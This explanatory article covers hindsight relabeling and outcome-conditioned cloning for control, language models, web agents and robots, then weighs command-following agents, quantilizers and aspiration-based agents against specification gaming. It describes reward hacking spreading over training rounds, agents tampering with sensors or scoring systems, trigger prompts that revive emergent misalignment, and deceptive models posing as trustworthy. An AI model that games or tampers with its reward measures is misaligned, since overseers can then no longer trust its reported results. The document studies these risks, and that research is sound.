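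The scores for short trips are more surprising because cloning has no mechanism for stitching. In the medium mazes, it still did better with short trips than with long ones, and it beat some of the value-based methods. With camera images, the four-legged robot reached 67 percent, behind only HIQL and contrastive learning. This is possibly because short trips contain fewer detours. In a long recording, the expert visits several unrelated places before it reaches the relabeled goal, while a short trip goes almost straight there. The network may have learned to head roughly toward the goal, which is often enough in a medium maze. Ghugare's group similarly attributes the little stitching it saw in cloned policies to chance regularities in the data. In the large maze, the four-legged robot's success fell to 3 percent.

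A value function doesn't guarantee success either. In the large maze with long trips, one of the simpler methods scored 16 percent, below cloning's 24 percent, while HIQL scored 91 percent with the same kind of value function. The difference comes from how the policy uses the values, and choosing a nearby intermediate goal seems to help a great deal.

Some of the value-based methods also do worse when outcomes depend on chance. One maze, the same size as the ordinary large maze, contains teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. With the four-legged robot, HIQL succeeded 42 percent of the time in this maze, compared with 91 percent in the ordinary one. A method that learns distances and assumes a deterministic environment fell from 75 to 35 percent with the robot, and from 86 to 4 percent with a simple moving point. These drops show that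 learning values doesn't by itself remove the bias toward lucky outcomes. Cloning scored about the same in both mazes, with 24 and 26 percent for the robot and 29 and 25 percent for the point, but its scores were so low in the ordinary maze that this is hardly a sign that it handles chance well.

Newer versions of cloning, such as CFGRL, have narrowed the gap on some of these tasks. In the largest point maze, however, CFGRL scored 30 percent, while the distance-learning method scored 68 percent in 2024 with long trips. Researchers also use the benchmark for conventional offline learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) fixes one goal per task and relabels the data with rewards for that goal, so that the benchmark can test algorithms that don't take goal commands.

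## Relabeling instructions for language models and robots

When the goal is a position or a return, a program can read the outcome from the record. But if the goal is an instruction such as "put the green container in the bowl", the record doesn't show which instruction the agent fulfilled, so a person or another model has to judge that from what happened. The agent then learns from that judgment as if it were correct.

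The results of relabeling depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. Suppose a language model answers each question correctly a quarter of the time, and a judge labels 80 percent of the right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones "correct". Of the answers labeled "correct", 84 percent are right. By the Bayes formula for OCBC, a model that clones these answers and receives the command "correct" will therefore be right 84 percent of the time. If the judge instead labels 20 percent of the wrong answers "correct", the figure drops to 57 percent. More data doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistakes on it.

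### Commands that ask for a good answer

Three papers from February 2023 applied relabeling to language models. All three methods label text by its quality and then prompt the model for high-quality text, so their commands are closer to UDRL's returns than to GCSL's goals.

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR). The model answers questions with some randomness, and a script compares each final answer with the known solution. The algorithm then replaces the original instruction with one that fits the result, in effect "give a correct answer" or "give a wrong answer". It trains the model to produce its own answer from the new instruction, then repeats the process with new answers.

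The model might learn to ignore the instruction, as Srivastava's group found with UDRL. To discourage this, the training loss includes a term that lowers the probability of each answer given the questions and instructions from other examples. A second term keeps the answers varied, and without it, accuracy at naming geometric shapes fell from 90 to 47 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-large, a small language model by later standards. Averaging their published scores gives 68 percent for HIR, 56 percent for cloning only the correct answers and 35 percent for PPO. More than half of HIR's lead over cloning comes from two tasks that involve tracking shuffled objects. PPO was a weak baseline, doing no better than the untrained model on several tasks.

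*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) trains a language model on text that compares answers. An example contains a question, a poor answer introduced by a word such as "bad", and a better answer introduced by a word such as "good". The model sees the poor answer while learning to predict the better one, so it can learn how they differ. After training, the prompt asks only for a good answer. People who compared summaries and dialogues preferred this model to one trained on good answers alone and to one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximizes a learned estimate of human ratings.

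Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea much earlier in training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code in the pretraining data, and a marker before each one shows whether its score is above a threshold. The model learns from all the text, but users prompt it with the "good" marker. This cut toxic language, leaked personal details and badly formatted code by up to a factor of ten and largely preserved the model's other abilities. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

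### Verbal feedback as the command

A grade discards most of a reviewer's opinion. An answer that is correct but long-winded and one that is concise but full of typos may both get 0.8. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use the reviewer's own words as the command. Their *feedback-conditional policy* is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

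where x is the task, o the response, c the feedback and π_ref the original model. This is the OCBC formula with feedback as the outcome. In use, the model receives the feedback that the user would like to be able to give, such as "correct and clear".

In the offline stage of training, Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, answers each math problem eight times. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes feedback on one right and one wrong answer, and the base model learns to predict both answers from the problem and the feedback. In the online stage, the model answers new problems conditioned on positive feedback. GPT-5-nano reviews these answers, and the model trains on them with the new reviews as labels, so a muddled answer is labeled as muddled even if the model was asked for a clear one.

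| Training | Average accuracy on five math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Cloning only correct answers | 30.4% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage | 28.8% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |

GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, samples several answers to one prompt and favors those with above-average rewards. On general reasoning, the feedback-conditional policy averaged 47.8 percent after both stages, practically equal to the 47.5 percent for GRPO after cloning only correct answers. GRPO alone averaged 43.9 percent. The large gain from the online stage fits the theory of repeated cloning, in which each round improves on the last when there is a single command. The online stage is close to that case because all its new data comes from positive commands.

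Luo and colleagues' model learns from feedback in words. Their setup also makes some use of a verifier, numerical scores and data filtering, although they say that the method needs none of these. They dropped problems on which all eight answers were right or all were wrong, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which feedback was positive, which helped to choose the commands.

It follows those commands. On the MATH500 benchmark, it scored 68.5 percent when asked for an accurate, clear answer and 17.1 percent when asked for an incoherent one. The untrained base model scored 63.8 percent. A standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 76 and 78 percent whatever feedback it was told to expect.

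Even accurate labels can cause problems over repeated rounds of training. When the commands included praise for concise answers, responses became shorter and training grew unstable. Luo's group suspects a loop in which short answers earn praise for brevity and then serve as examples for the next request. Removing feedback about length solved the problem. Models that revise an answer after reading a critique face a related risk. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that they may learn to obey incorrect critiques.

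### New tasks for failed agents

Relabeling can also give an attempt a different task instead of a grade. The simplest case is arithmetic. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) changes the target in the prompt to the result the model reached. For example, if the target is 24 and the model writes an expression equal to 22, the new target can be 22. A calculator can confirm the label. This works only if the prompt includes a target, because a wrong answer to "what is 17 times 24?" generally doesn't answer any similar version of that question.

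Agents that use websites and software need a more elaborate judge. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. It has failed the original request but has done a perfectly good price comparison. Ding's system turns such runs into training data in four steps:

1. It classifies the failure and discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations.
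2. It lists what the agent found or achieved, using only facts that appear in the record.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a request that the run would have fulfilled, and a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks it. Normally both must be confident that the request fits.
4. The system saves the run with its new request. It also saves a comparison in which the new request is a better match for the run than the original one.

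The comparison records that the run failed at its first task, information that GCSL discards. Without these comparisons, the success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points.

Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 successful and 3,000 failed runs from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. On 200 new tasks, the model succeeded 26.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent after training on the successes alone. Relabeling all the failures cost about three dollars. Two more rounds using the model's own failures raised the success rate only to 28.2 percent, and fewer of those failures could be relabeled.

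Ding also varied the quality of the labels. Human annotators estimated how many accepted requests were invalid.

| How the system chose requests | Invalid requests | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models had to agree | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| The same model judged twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One model judged once | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random requests | Not measured | 20.4% |

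Better labels consistently produced better agents. With random requests, the agent did worse than with the full method but better than with successful runs alone, so Ding's description of random requests as harmful holds only relative to the full method. The agent may have learned how to operate the websites regardless of the request. The study is a single-author preprint, so its exact figures need replication.

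In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) change the trajectory as well as the goal. In one of their examples, an agent in a text-based grid world failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way. Their method, ECHO, generated a plan for fetching the star and stored it in the agent's memory, without retraining the model. Ordinary relabeling couldn't have produced an example of fetching the star because the agent never picked it up.

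The drawback is that the example no longer records something that happened. Hu and colleagues tested 40 rewritten plans by giving them to the agent, and 34 led to the goal. Two failed because they contained impossible steps, and four because the agent departed from the plan. Across ten grid worlds with 16 requests each, ECHO's average reward was 80 percent higher than that of a standard agent without memory and 42 percent higher than that of the next best method.

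The advantage was smaller in a simulated office, where the agent had to question colleagues to find information. ECHO needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the standard agent, but an agent that wrote general notes on its mistakes was somewhat more accurate than ECHO. Ding later turned ECHO's rewritten plans into training data and got 21.6 percent on WebArena, about five points less than with unaltered trajectories. He attributes the lower score partly to rewriting that amplifies errors in reasoning.

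*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) also leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses relabeled runs to build a written knowledge base. A failed run provides notes on what went wrong, and relabeling it with a task it did fulfill lets it also provide notes on what to do. Relabeling raised the share of successful runs used to build the knowledge base from half to about two thirds, and success improved on all the benchmarks tested.

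### Robots that pick up the wrong object

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Engineers usually train it on demonstrations first and then with reinforcement learning. GRPO stalls if the robot never succeeds, because no attempt in the group is better than the average. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels those failures while the robot is still learning the task.

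The robot attempts each task eight times. If the average reward is below 0.8, a vision-language model receives a video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. It then writes an instruction that matches what the robot did, or it can answer "Nothing" if the robot touched none of the objects. In a separate step, the same model scores all eight attempts under the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure. GRPO then trains the robot on both the original and the new instruction. Unlike cloning, GRPO penalizes attempts that don't fit the new instruction.

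The robot chose its actions under the old instruction, so the update has to correct for the change in instruction. The exact correction multiplies together the probability ratios from all the steps so far. In these experiments, the median product was about two trillionths, too small to learn from. Xu's group uses only the ratio for the current step. This introduces some bias, but the median ratio was 0.94.

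In one simulated task, a robot had to close a microwave. It never succeeded at first, but it sometimes put a mug inside or pulled the door open. Its success rate stayed at zero with GRPO alone but rose to 60 percent within 60 training steps with relabeling. On a wider set of simulated tasks, relabeling took about six steps to match the level GRPO reached in 30. A physical arm had to put a green container in a bowl but at first often grabbed a roll of tape instead. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56 percent of the time with relabeling and 22 percent without, a large difference, though on only one task.

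Xu and colleagues also adapted HIR to their simulated tasks. After 20 training steps, its success rate was 1.5 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for GRPO and 29.1 percent for their own method. This suggests that cloning relabeled attempts is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning on these tasks, although HIR's inventors might have tuned it better.

Cloning did work in a navigation task where the agent also had an expert to correct it. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026), an agent follows written directions through simulated buildings, and an expert program supplies the right action at every step. When the agent strays, the directions no longer describe its route, so a vision-language model writes new ones for the route it took. The agent then clones its own actions with the new directions as the command.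 Cloning detours does no harm if the directions describe them. In GCSL, the goal specifies only the destination, so the agent can learn to take detours to reach it.

Kim and colleagues weight each example by a score for how well the directions match the images, with particular attention to landmarks. This raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2 to 62.6 percent on the R2R-CE benchmark, but by only about one point on RxR-CE, which has much longer directions.

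The weighting was essential. When all the generated directions counted fully, success was 58.6 percent, still slightly better than without relabeling, but a measure that also rewards short routes fell from 49.2 to 46.3. Using a smaller model that wrote poorer directions had nearly the same effect. With bad labels, the agent evidently reached its destination slightly more often but learned to take longer routes.

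### Instructions that ask for the flaw

Inoculation prompting also changes the instruction, but its purpose is to keep the model from learning a flaw in the training answers, such as code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) rewrite the training prompts to ask for exactly that kind of code. In four settings, models trained this way showed less of the unwanted behavior under ordinary prompts and kept most of the abilities they were meant to learn. Prompts that drew out the flaw more strongly before training worked better.

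Wichers and colleagues introduce inoculation prompting as a remedy for imperfect training signals. Comparing it with hindsight relabeling is an interpretation, but the training examples look much alike. Both methods change the instruction to fit the response, then train the model on that response under the new instruction. HIR, for example, labels a wrong answer "give a wrong answer". But HIR checks every answer, while inoculation prompting can use the same prompt for a whole dataset.

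If the comparison holds, a prompt should still be able to bring out the flaw, and it can. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied models trained on insecure code. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, meaning harmful behavior on unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts made this behavior very rare by default, but "You are evil" easily brought it back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-4.1, including harmful behavior under a benign system prompt. The models had linked the behavior to more instructions than the one used in training.

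### What a wrong label teaches

If the vision-language model mistakes the tape for the green container, it labels the robot's attempt "put the green container in the bowl", and the robot learns that these words refer to the tape. Training on this false label makes the robot more reliable at doing the wrong thing. This problem differs from the bias toward lucky outcomes, where the label is true because the robot that slid across the ice did reach its goal.

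Xu's group directly tested how much it matters that instructions match behavior. When they shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts in the microwave task, leaving the movements and rewards unchanged, the success rate fell from 94 percent to zero. Ding's agents did much better than this with random requests, perhaps because they also had 500 correctly labeled successes. The microwave robot began with no successes, so it depended on the relabeled attempts to learn what the instruction's words meant.

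A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Xu and colleagues use one model to write the instruction and to score it, so if it mistakes the tape for the container, it may do so both times. The original task has some protection because its reward comes from the simulator or a person. Letting the model answer "Nothing" or "unsure" also helps, and the robots learned more slowly when Xu's group removed that option. But rejecting uncertain cases can also discard valid data. Annotators found that 39 percent of the WebArena requests rejected by Ding's confidence filter were valid.

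Ding calculates that with 2.9 percent invalid labels, relabeling is worthwhile unless a wrong label does more than about 33 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is reassuring if the errors are scattered, but they could be concentrated in one kind of instruction. Suppose that 5 percent of requests contain the word "cheapest" and that all the errors fall on those requests. More than half of the examples with that word would then be wrong, and the agent could learn a false meaning for it even though 97 percent of its training data was correctly labeled. Checking a sample of labels for each kind of instruction would reveal this problem, which an overall error rate would hide.

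## Commands instead of maximization as a safety property

An agent that maximizes a score may do so in a way that defeats the score's purpose, which is called *specification gaming*. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a trained agent drove in a small circle to keep hitting the same boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved for fast walking grew large legs and fell over. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several such examples.

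OCBC might avoid this problem. Its loss measures how accurately the agent imitates and doesn't favor higher returns, so the user can command a return of 100 even if 500 is possible. If the danger comes from maximizing the score, an agent that has only learned to carry out commands could be safer.

Few people have made this argument for UDRL itself. Most versions concern Decision Transformers, which take the same kind of command. They appear on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research. Sam Marks's *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022) gives a detailed version, which starts by comparing two ways to make a picture of a cat. A program that adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator given the caption "cat" produces a normal picture,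 because it samples from the kind of images it was trained on. Marks hopes for agents that work like the image generator. A Decision Transformer trained on recordings of people playing a game should, when commanded to get a high score, play like a person who scores well. He describes parts of his case as "suggestive argument sketches" that deserve testing.

*Take 13*, an Alignment Forum post from December 2022, applies the idea to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to get the highest rating it can, even by exploiting the raters' biases. A model trained on text labeled with ratings can instead be asked for text with a rating that is high but that people regularly earn. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly point out that the user of a Decision Transformer can ask for exactly the level of reward the task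 needs, and so avoid drawing out more capability than necessary.

### How far a command can change behavior

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let q be the share of trajectories in the data that have the commanded outcome e, and let b be any behavior, such as breaking a vase. Among the trajectories with that outcome, the share that include b is

P(b | e) = P(b) · P(e | b) / q ≤ P(b) / q

because P(e | b) can't exceed 1. Conditioning on an outcome therefore makes any behavior at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the data. For an outcome that occurs in 1 percent of the data, the factor is 100. If one recorded trajectory in a million breaks a vase, at most one in 10,000 does so under this command. A maximizer has no such limit. If breaking the vase earns the highest score, it breaks the vase every time, however rare that was in the data.

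The limit depends on how common the outcome is in the data, and an outcome that sounds modest can be rare. Suppose one in 10,000 trajectories in a dataset returned 50 and almost all the others returned either 0 or 100. A command for 50 then allows a factor of 10,000, far more than a command for 100. Asking for a range, such as any return in the top tenth of the data, avoids this problem because the user knows in advance how common the outcome is.

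### Quantilizers

An agent given the command "a return in the top tenth" closely resembles a *quantilizer*, a design that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to cure cancer, which could reduce cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. Few people would do that, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do so.

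Taylor's guarantee limits costs that the utility function leaves out. With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. She also proves that quantilizers earn the most expected utility among strategies that keep costs within this limit. However, they do poorly in repeated games, and they depend entirely on the choice of trusted distribution.

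A quantilizer ranks actions by their expected utility, whereas return commands rely on labels that record what happened. In a random environment, the top tenth of returns therefore includes lucky gambles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists this problem among the fundamental limitations of Decision Transformers, since more data doesn't remove it.

Carey defines true performance as the measured reward plus a hidden reward for everything the measure leaves out. If the hidden reward is never positive and averages at least −k in the demonstrations, the quantilizer's true performance is guaranteed to be at least its average measured reward minus k/q. If k is 0.5, a 0.1-quantilizer may lose up to 5 points to hidden harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer up to 50. This guarantee fails if the hidden reward can be positive without limit, because a few demonstrations with enormous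 hidden benefits could offset many harmful ones in the average, and the top tenth might contain only the harmful ones. In that case, only plain imitation of all the demonstrations has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games in which the measured reward differed from the real aim. The quantilizers cloned only the top-scoring share of human demonstrations, as ranked by the measured reward. Neither they nor the simple baseline that Chen's group used for the Decision Transformer took a command as input.

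| Game | Measured reward | Real aim | Quantilizers compared with cloning all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish line quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Hop forward without falling | Much better with q = 0.01, little different with larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

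Conventional reinforcement learning agents exploited the measure in all three games. The hopping robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat these agents every time, but so did plain imitation. Selecting the best demonstrations clearly improved on imitation only in Hopper, so most of the protection came from staying close to what people had done. The theory didn't predict this pattern well. Its guarantee covers only Video Pinball, where the hidden reward is never positive, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper.

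The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a reason to expect only modest gains. A quantilizer with q close to 1 is about as safe and capable as the people it imitates. With a smaller q, it becomes more capable by selecting rarer actions, but people have the least reason to trust those actions.

### Where the limit breaks down

The limit of 1/q holds for a policy that fits the data exactly, but a neural network only approximates such a policy from a finite sample. If the network gives a probability of 0.001 at each step to an action that never occurs in the data, the agent has a 63 percent chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 steps. A commenter on Marks's post points out that if people always keep away from the vase, an agent that drifts too close may do anything.

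A command for a return that never occurs in the data has a q of zero, so there is no limit, and what the agent does depends on how the network generalizes. Such commands are common because, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of Decision Transformers generally set the starting command above the highest theoretically possible return. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could make Decision Transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly, because users can easily ask for a return far higher than any in the training data.

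In random environments, the limit can fail even with perfect data and an in-range command. Suppose a robot delivers parcels. On nine trips out of ten, the road is clear and delivery is certain. On the rest, the road is blocked and the robot can get through only by crossing somebody's flower beds. The people who recorded the data crossed them on 1 in 100 blocked trips and otherwise turned back.

In the data, 90.1 percent of trips end in a delivery, so the command "deliver" should make any behavior at most 1.11 times as likely. Only one recorded trip in 1,000 crossed the flower beds, but every delivery from a blocked road did. A policy cloned from relabeled data therefore always crosses them when the road is blocked. This happens on one trip in ten, so the policy crosses the flower beds 100 times as often as the people did.

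The limit of 1/q may not hold for a whole trajectory, because the agent applies the command afresh in every state. At the blocked road, the commanded outcome has a probability of only 1 percent, so the limit from there on is 100. The limit of 1/q does hold for the whole trajectory if the environment is deterministic, because such an environment never turns a common outcome into a rare one partway through.

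### Who chooses the command

The version of UDRL that Srivastava's group built pushes toward high returns by keeping a buffer of its best trajectories and using optimistic commands. Hubinger and colleagues expect fine-tuning a language model on trajectories selected for high reward to be essentially the same as updating it by reinforcement learning. If so, the supervised loss offers little protection, because selecting the trajectories still maximizes reward.

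A defender can reply that the pressure comes from the rule that issues the commands, which a designer can replace without changing how the policy learns. Marks compares three rules for an agent that keeps training on its own new episodes:

- **A fixed return.** The agent always receives the same satisfactory target, such as 100. This resembles a *satisficer*, an agent that looks for an option that is good enough.
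- **A fixed percentile.** The agent receives, say, the 95th percentile of the returns so far. This resembles a quantilizer, and the target rises as the agent improves.
- **A bias that grows exponentially with the return.** The agent mostly receives very high targets, as in Kumar's reward-conditioned policies.

Marks prefers the second rule and is more nervous about the third. He shows that the third gives the same policy as maximizing expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the original policy. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and developers often use it when they train language models by reinforcement learning. So with this choice of targets, commanding and maximizing lead to the same behavior.

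Under the first rule, which looks the safest, repeated cloning on a single command still approaches the policy most likely to fulfill that command. An agent with a fixed target of 100 learns to prefer whatever makes exactly 100 most certain, even though it doesn't learn to prefer 200.

The commenter on Marks's post warned that taking control of the scoring system might be the surest way to hit any particular score, however modest. Marks answered that the agent doesn't try to make the score likely and only imitates past episodes that had it. That is correct for a single round, but the difference between imitating those episodes and making the score likely fades over many rounds. Suppose honest play hits the target a fifth of the time and tampering always hits it. Each round then multiplies the odds of tampering by five, so tampering that starts in one episode out of 10,000 reaches 61 percent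 of episodes after six rounds.

### How fast the limits multiply

A limit of 1/q applies to one round of relabeling and cloning. If the next round trains on the agent's own episodes, its limit is relative to those episodes, not the original data. Three rounds that each imitate the top 10 percent therefore allow a factor of 10 · 10 · 10 = 1,000, the same limit as one round that imitates the top 0.1 percent.

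Marks hopes that bad behavior would at least spread slowly enough for people to notice. In the comments, he imagines an agent that has stored 10,000 episodes, imitates the best 5 percent and has just found a way to hack its reward. The hack is one of 500 episodes to imitate, so a policy that suddenly hacked every time would match the other 499 poorly. A commenter expected a much faster change, arguing that a capable network would learn from one episode that far higher rewards exist. Marks replied that the algorithm takes its target from the stored episodes, not from the network's beliefs about rewards.

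Marks's description fits the algorithm he proposes, but "slowly" may still mean only a few rounds. Suppose each round replaces all 10,000 episodes and every hack ranks among the best 500.

| Round | Hacks among the 10,000 stored episodes | Share of the best 500 | New policy's rate of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 400 | 80% | 80% |

People would have to notice the hack when it appeared in only 20, or at most 400, of 10,000 episodes. They might have even less time if the network generalizes from its first success.

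One of Marks's suggestions is to draw a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human recordings. If each round imitates the top 10 percent, a half share lowers the largest possible increase after three rounds from a factor of 1,000 to 280. The increase still grows about fivefold with each later round. It stops growing only if human recordings make up more than 90 percent of the data, and with 95 percent it levels off at a factor of 19. The same limit that keeps the agent from drifting far toward harmful behavior also applies to useful new strategies, so it restricts how much the agent can improve.

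### When the measurement is wrong

Relabeling records the outcome that a sensor, a program or a person reported. If the agent interfered with the report, the trajectory gets the wrong label. Marks mentions a test environment in which an agent should water tomatoes but can instead put a bucket on its head so that it sees no dry ones. If the reward is based on what the agent sees, relabeling labels this trajectory as a successful example of watering every tomato.

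Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a diamond in a vault. A user may want to condition a predictive model on the diamond being there, but can only condition on the camera showing a diamond. The camera would also show one if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the camera. A command can likewise refer only to what was measured, even when the model is trained by supervised learning.

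A moderate command can still help. Suppose people water between 5 and 15 of 20 tomatoes, and the bucket always produces a reading of 20. A maximizer would learn to use the bucket. So would an agent commanded to water 20, because only the bucket has that label in the recorded data. An agent commanded to water 12 would imitate only people who actually watered the tomatoes. *Take 13* similarly argues that conditioning still exploits human raters' biases to some extent, and does so more as the score becomes more extreme.

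The defense works only if tampering produces unusual scores, but tampering can produce ordinary ones just as easily. If tampered trajectories are spread over all the labels, a moderate command is no safer than a high one. Someone could also corrupt the labels on purpose. *Decision Transformer* (2021) warns that malicious people could design rewards that lead the model to behave in unintended ways.

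### Harmful ways to follow a modest command

A command specifies an outcome but not how to bring it about. Suppose a robot learns to clear desks from recordings in which people filed the papers 80 percent of the time and threw them away the rest of the time. Both leave the desk clear, so the robot would throw the papers away 20 percent of the time when commanded to clear it. Asking for a half-clear desk wouldn't help, and might make things worse if the people who stopped halfway were mostly the ones who threw papers away.

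Marks answers that human data contains values that the score leaves out. If nobody in the recordings knocks over a vase, an agent that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if the reward ignores vases. This is plausible and agrees with Carey's results, where imitation provided most of the benefit. But then the safety comes from the people in the data and would exist without commands.

The original UDRL lacks this protection because it starts with random actions and then imitates only its own behavior. A robot that moves randomly may break a vase in one of every ten trajectories, and a guarantee of at most ten times that rate is worthless because it allows a broken vase in every trajectory. This may be why the forum posts instead discuss Decision Transformers trained on human behavior.

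Human data isn't always trustworthy either. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model asked to continue a plan written by "a good person". The model might write as someone who only believes they are good. If the prompt asks for extraordinary ability, the most plausible writer could be a deceptive AI system posing as a good person. Marks also concedes that the argument doesn't address the possibility that a network develops its own goals in training and only appears to imitate.

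### Agents designed to hit a target

Commanding a moderate return is pointless if the agent doesn't obey. The returns obtained by one of Srivastava's agents had a correlation of about 0.98 with the commanded returns, but *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* reports that return-conditioned policies often don't reliably change their behavior when the requested return changes. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) treat matching the requested return as a goal in its own right, alongside achieving high returns. They want users to be able to control an agent's performance, a more practical aim than preventing specification gaming.

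*Aspiration-based agents* are designed to meet a target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an algorithm for them, developed with Jobst Heitzig, who studies such agents in the SatisfIA project. The user names several quantities and a set of acceptable expected totals, called the *aspiration set*. For example, an order for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each would be a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost. The agent doesn't try to maximize or minimize any of these quantities.

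The algorithm needs a model of the environment, which must have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one. With a single quantity and a single target value, it works roughly as follows:

1. It computes the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can still achieve from every state and after every action.
2. In the current state, it picks a candidate action freely. If the target lies outside that action's range, the algorithm also picks an action whose range lies on the other side of the target.
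3. It mixes the two actions so that the expected total equals the target. If the target is 5, the first action can achieve 6 to 10 and the second 0 to 4, the agent aims for 6 after the first and 4 after the second, and takes each half the time.
4. After the environment responds, it sets a new target for the state the agent has reached, and repeats the procedure from there.

These agents differ most from UDRL in the last step. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a good state, from which the agent can achieve 4 to 10, or a bad one, from which it can achieve 0 to 4. On average, it can achieve 2 to 7. If its target is 4.5, the midpoint of this range, the agent aims for 7 in the good state and 2 in the bad one, the midpoints of their ranges. The average is still 4.5. A UDRL agent would keep 4.5 as its target in the bad state, where it can achieve at most 4. The aspiration-based agent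 lowers its target after bad luck, so it has no reason to compensate by extreme means, as the robot on the blocked road did.

Dima and colleagues prove that if the model is correct and the target is achievable, the agent's expected total lies in the aspiration set, even in a random environment. Return-conditioned cloning has no comparable guarantee. The proof covers only the average across episodes, so an agent with a target of 5 may alternate between totals of 0 and 10. The researchers suggest choosing actions that keep this variation small.

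The free choice in step 2 leaves room for other safety criteria. For example, the agent can stay close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether by malfunction or on purpose. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these criteria and recommend using them only to make some actions more likely than others. They also consider random choice itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

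These agents still need some of the methods used for maximization. With one quantity, step 1 finds the range by computing the policies with the lowest and highest expected totals, so a fault in the later steps could leave a working maximizer. The aspiration set also refers to measured quantities, so the guarantee does not protect against a corrupted measure. Dima and colleagues tested how much computation the algorithm needs, and found that on random environments with two actions per state, the number of reference policies it had to try grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. They mention promising early results for learning without a known model, but they did not test whether their agents cause less harm than maximizers.
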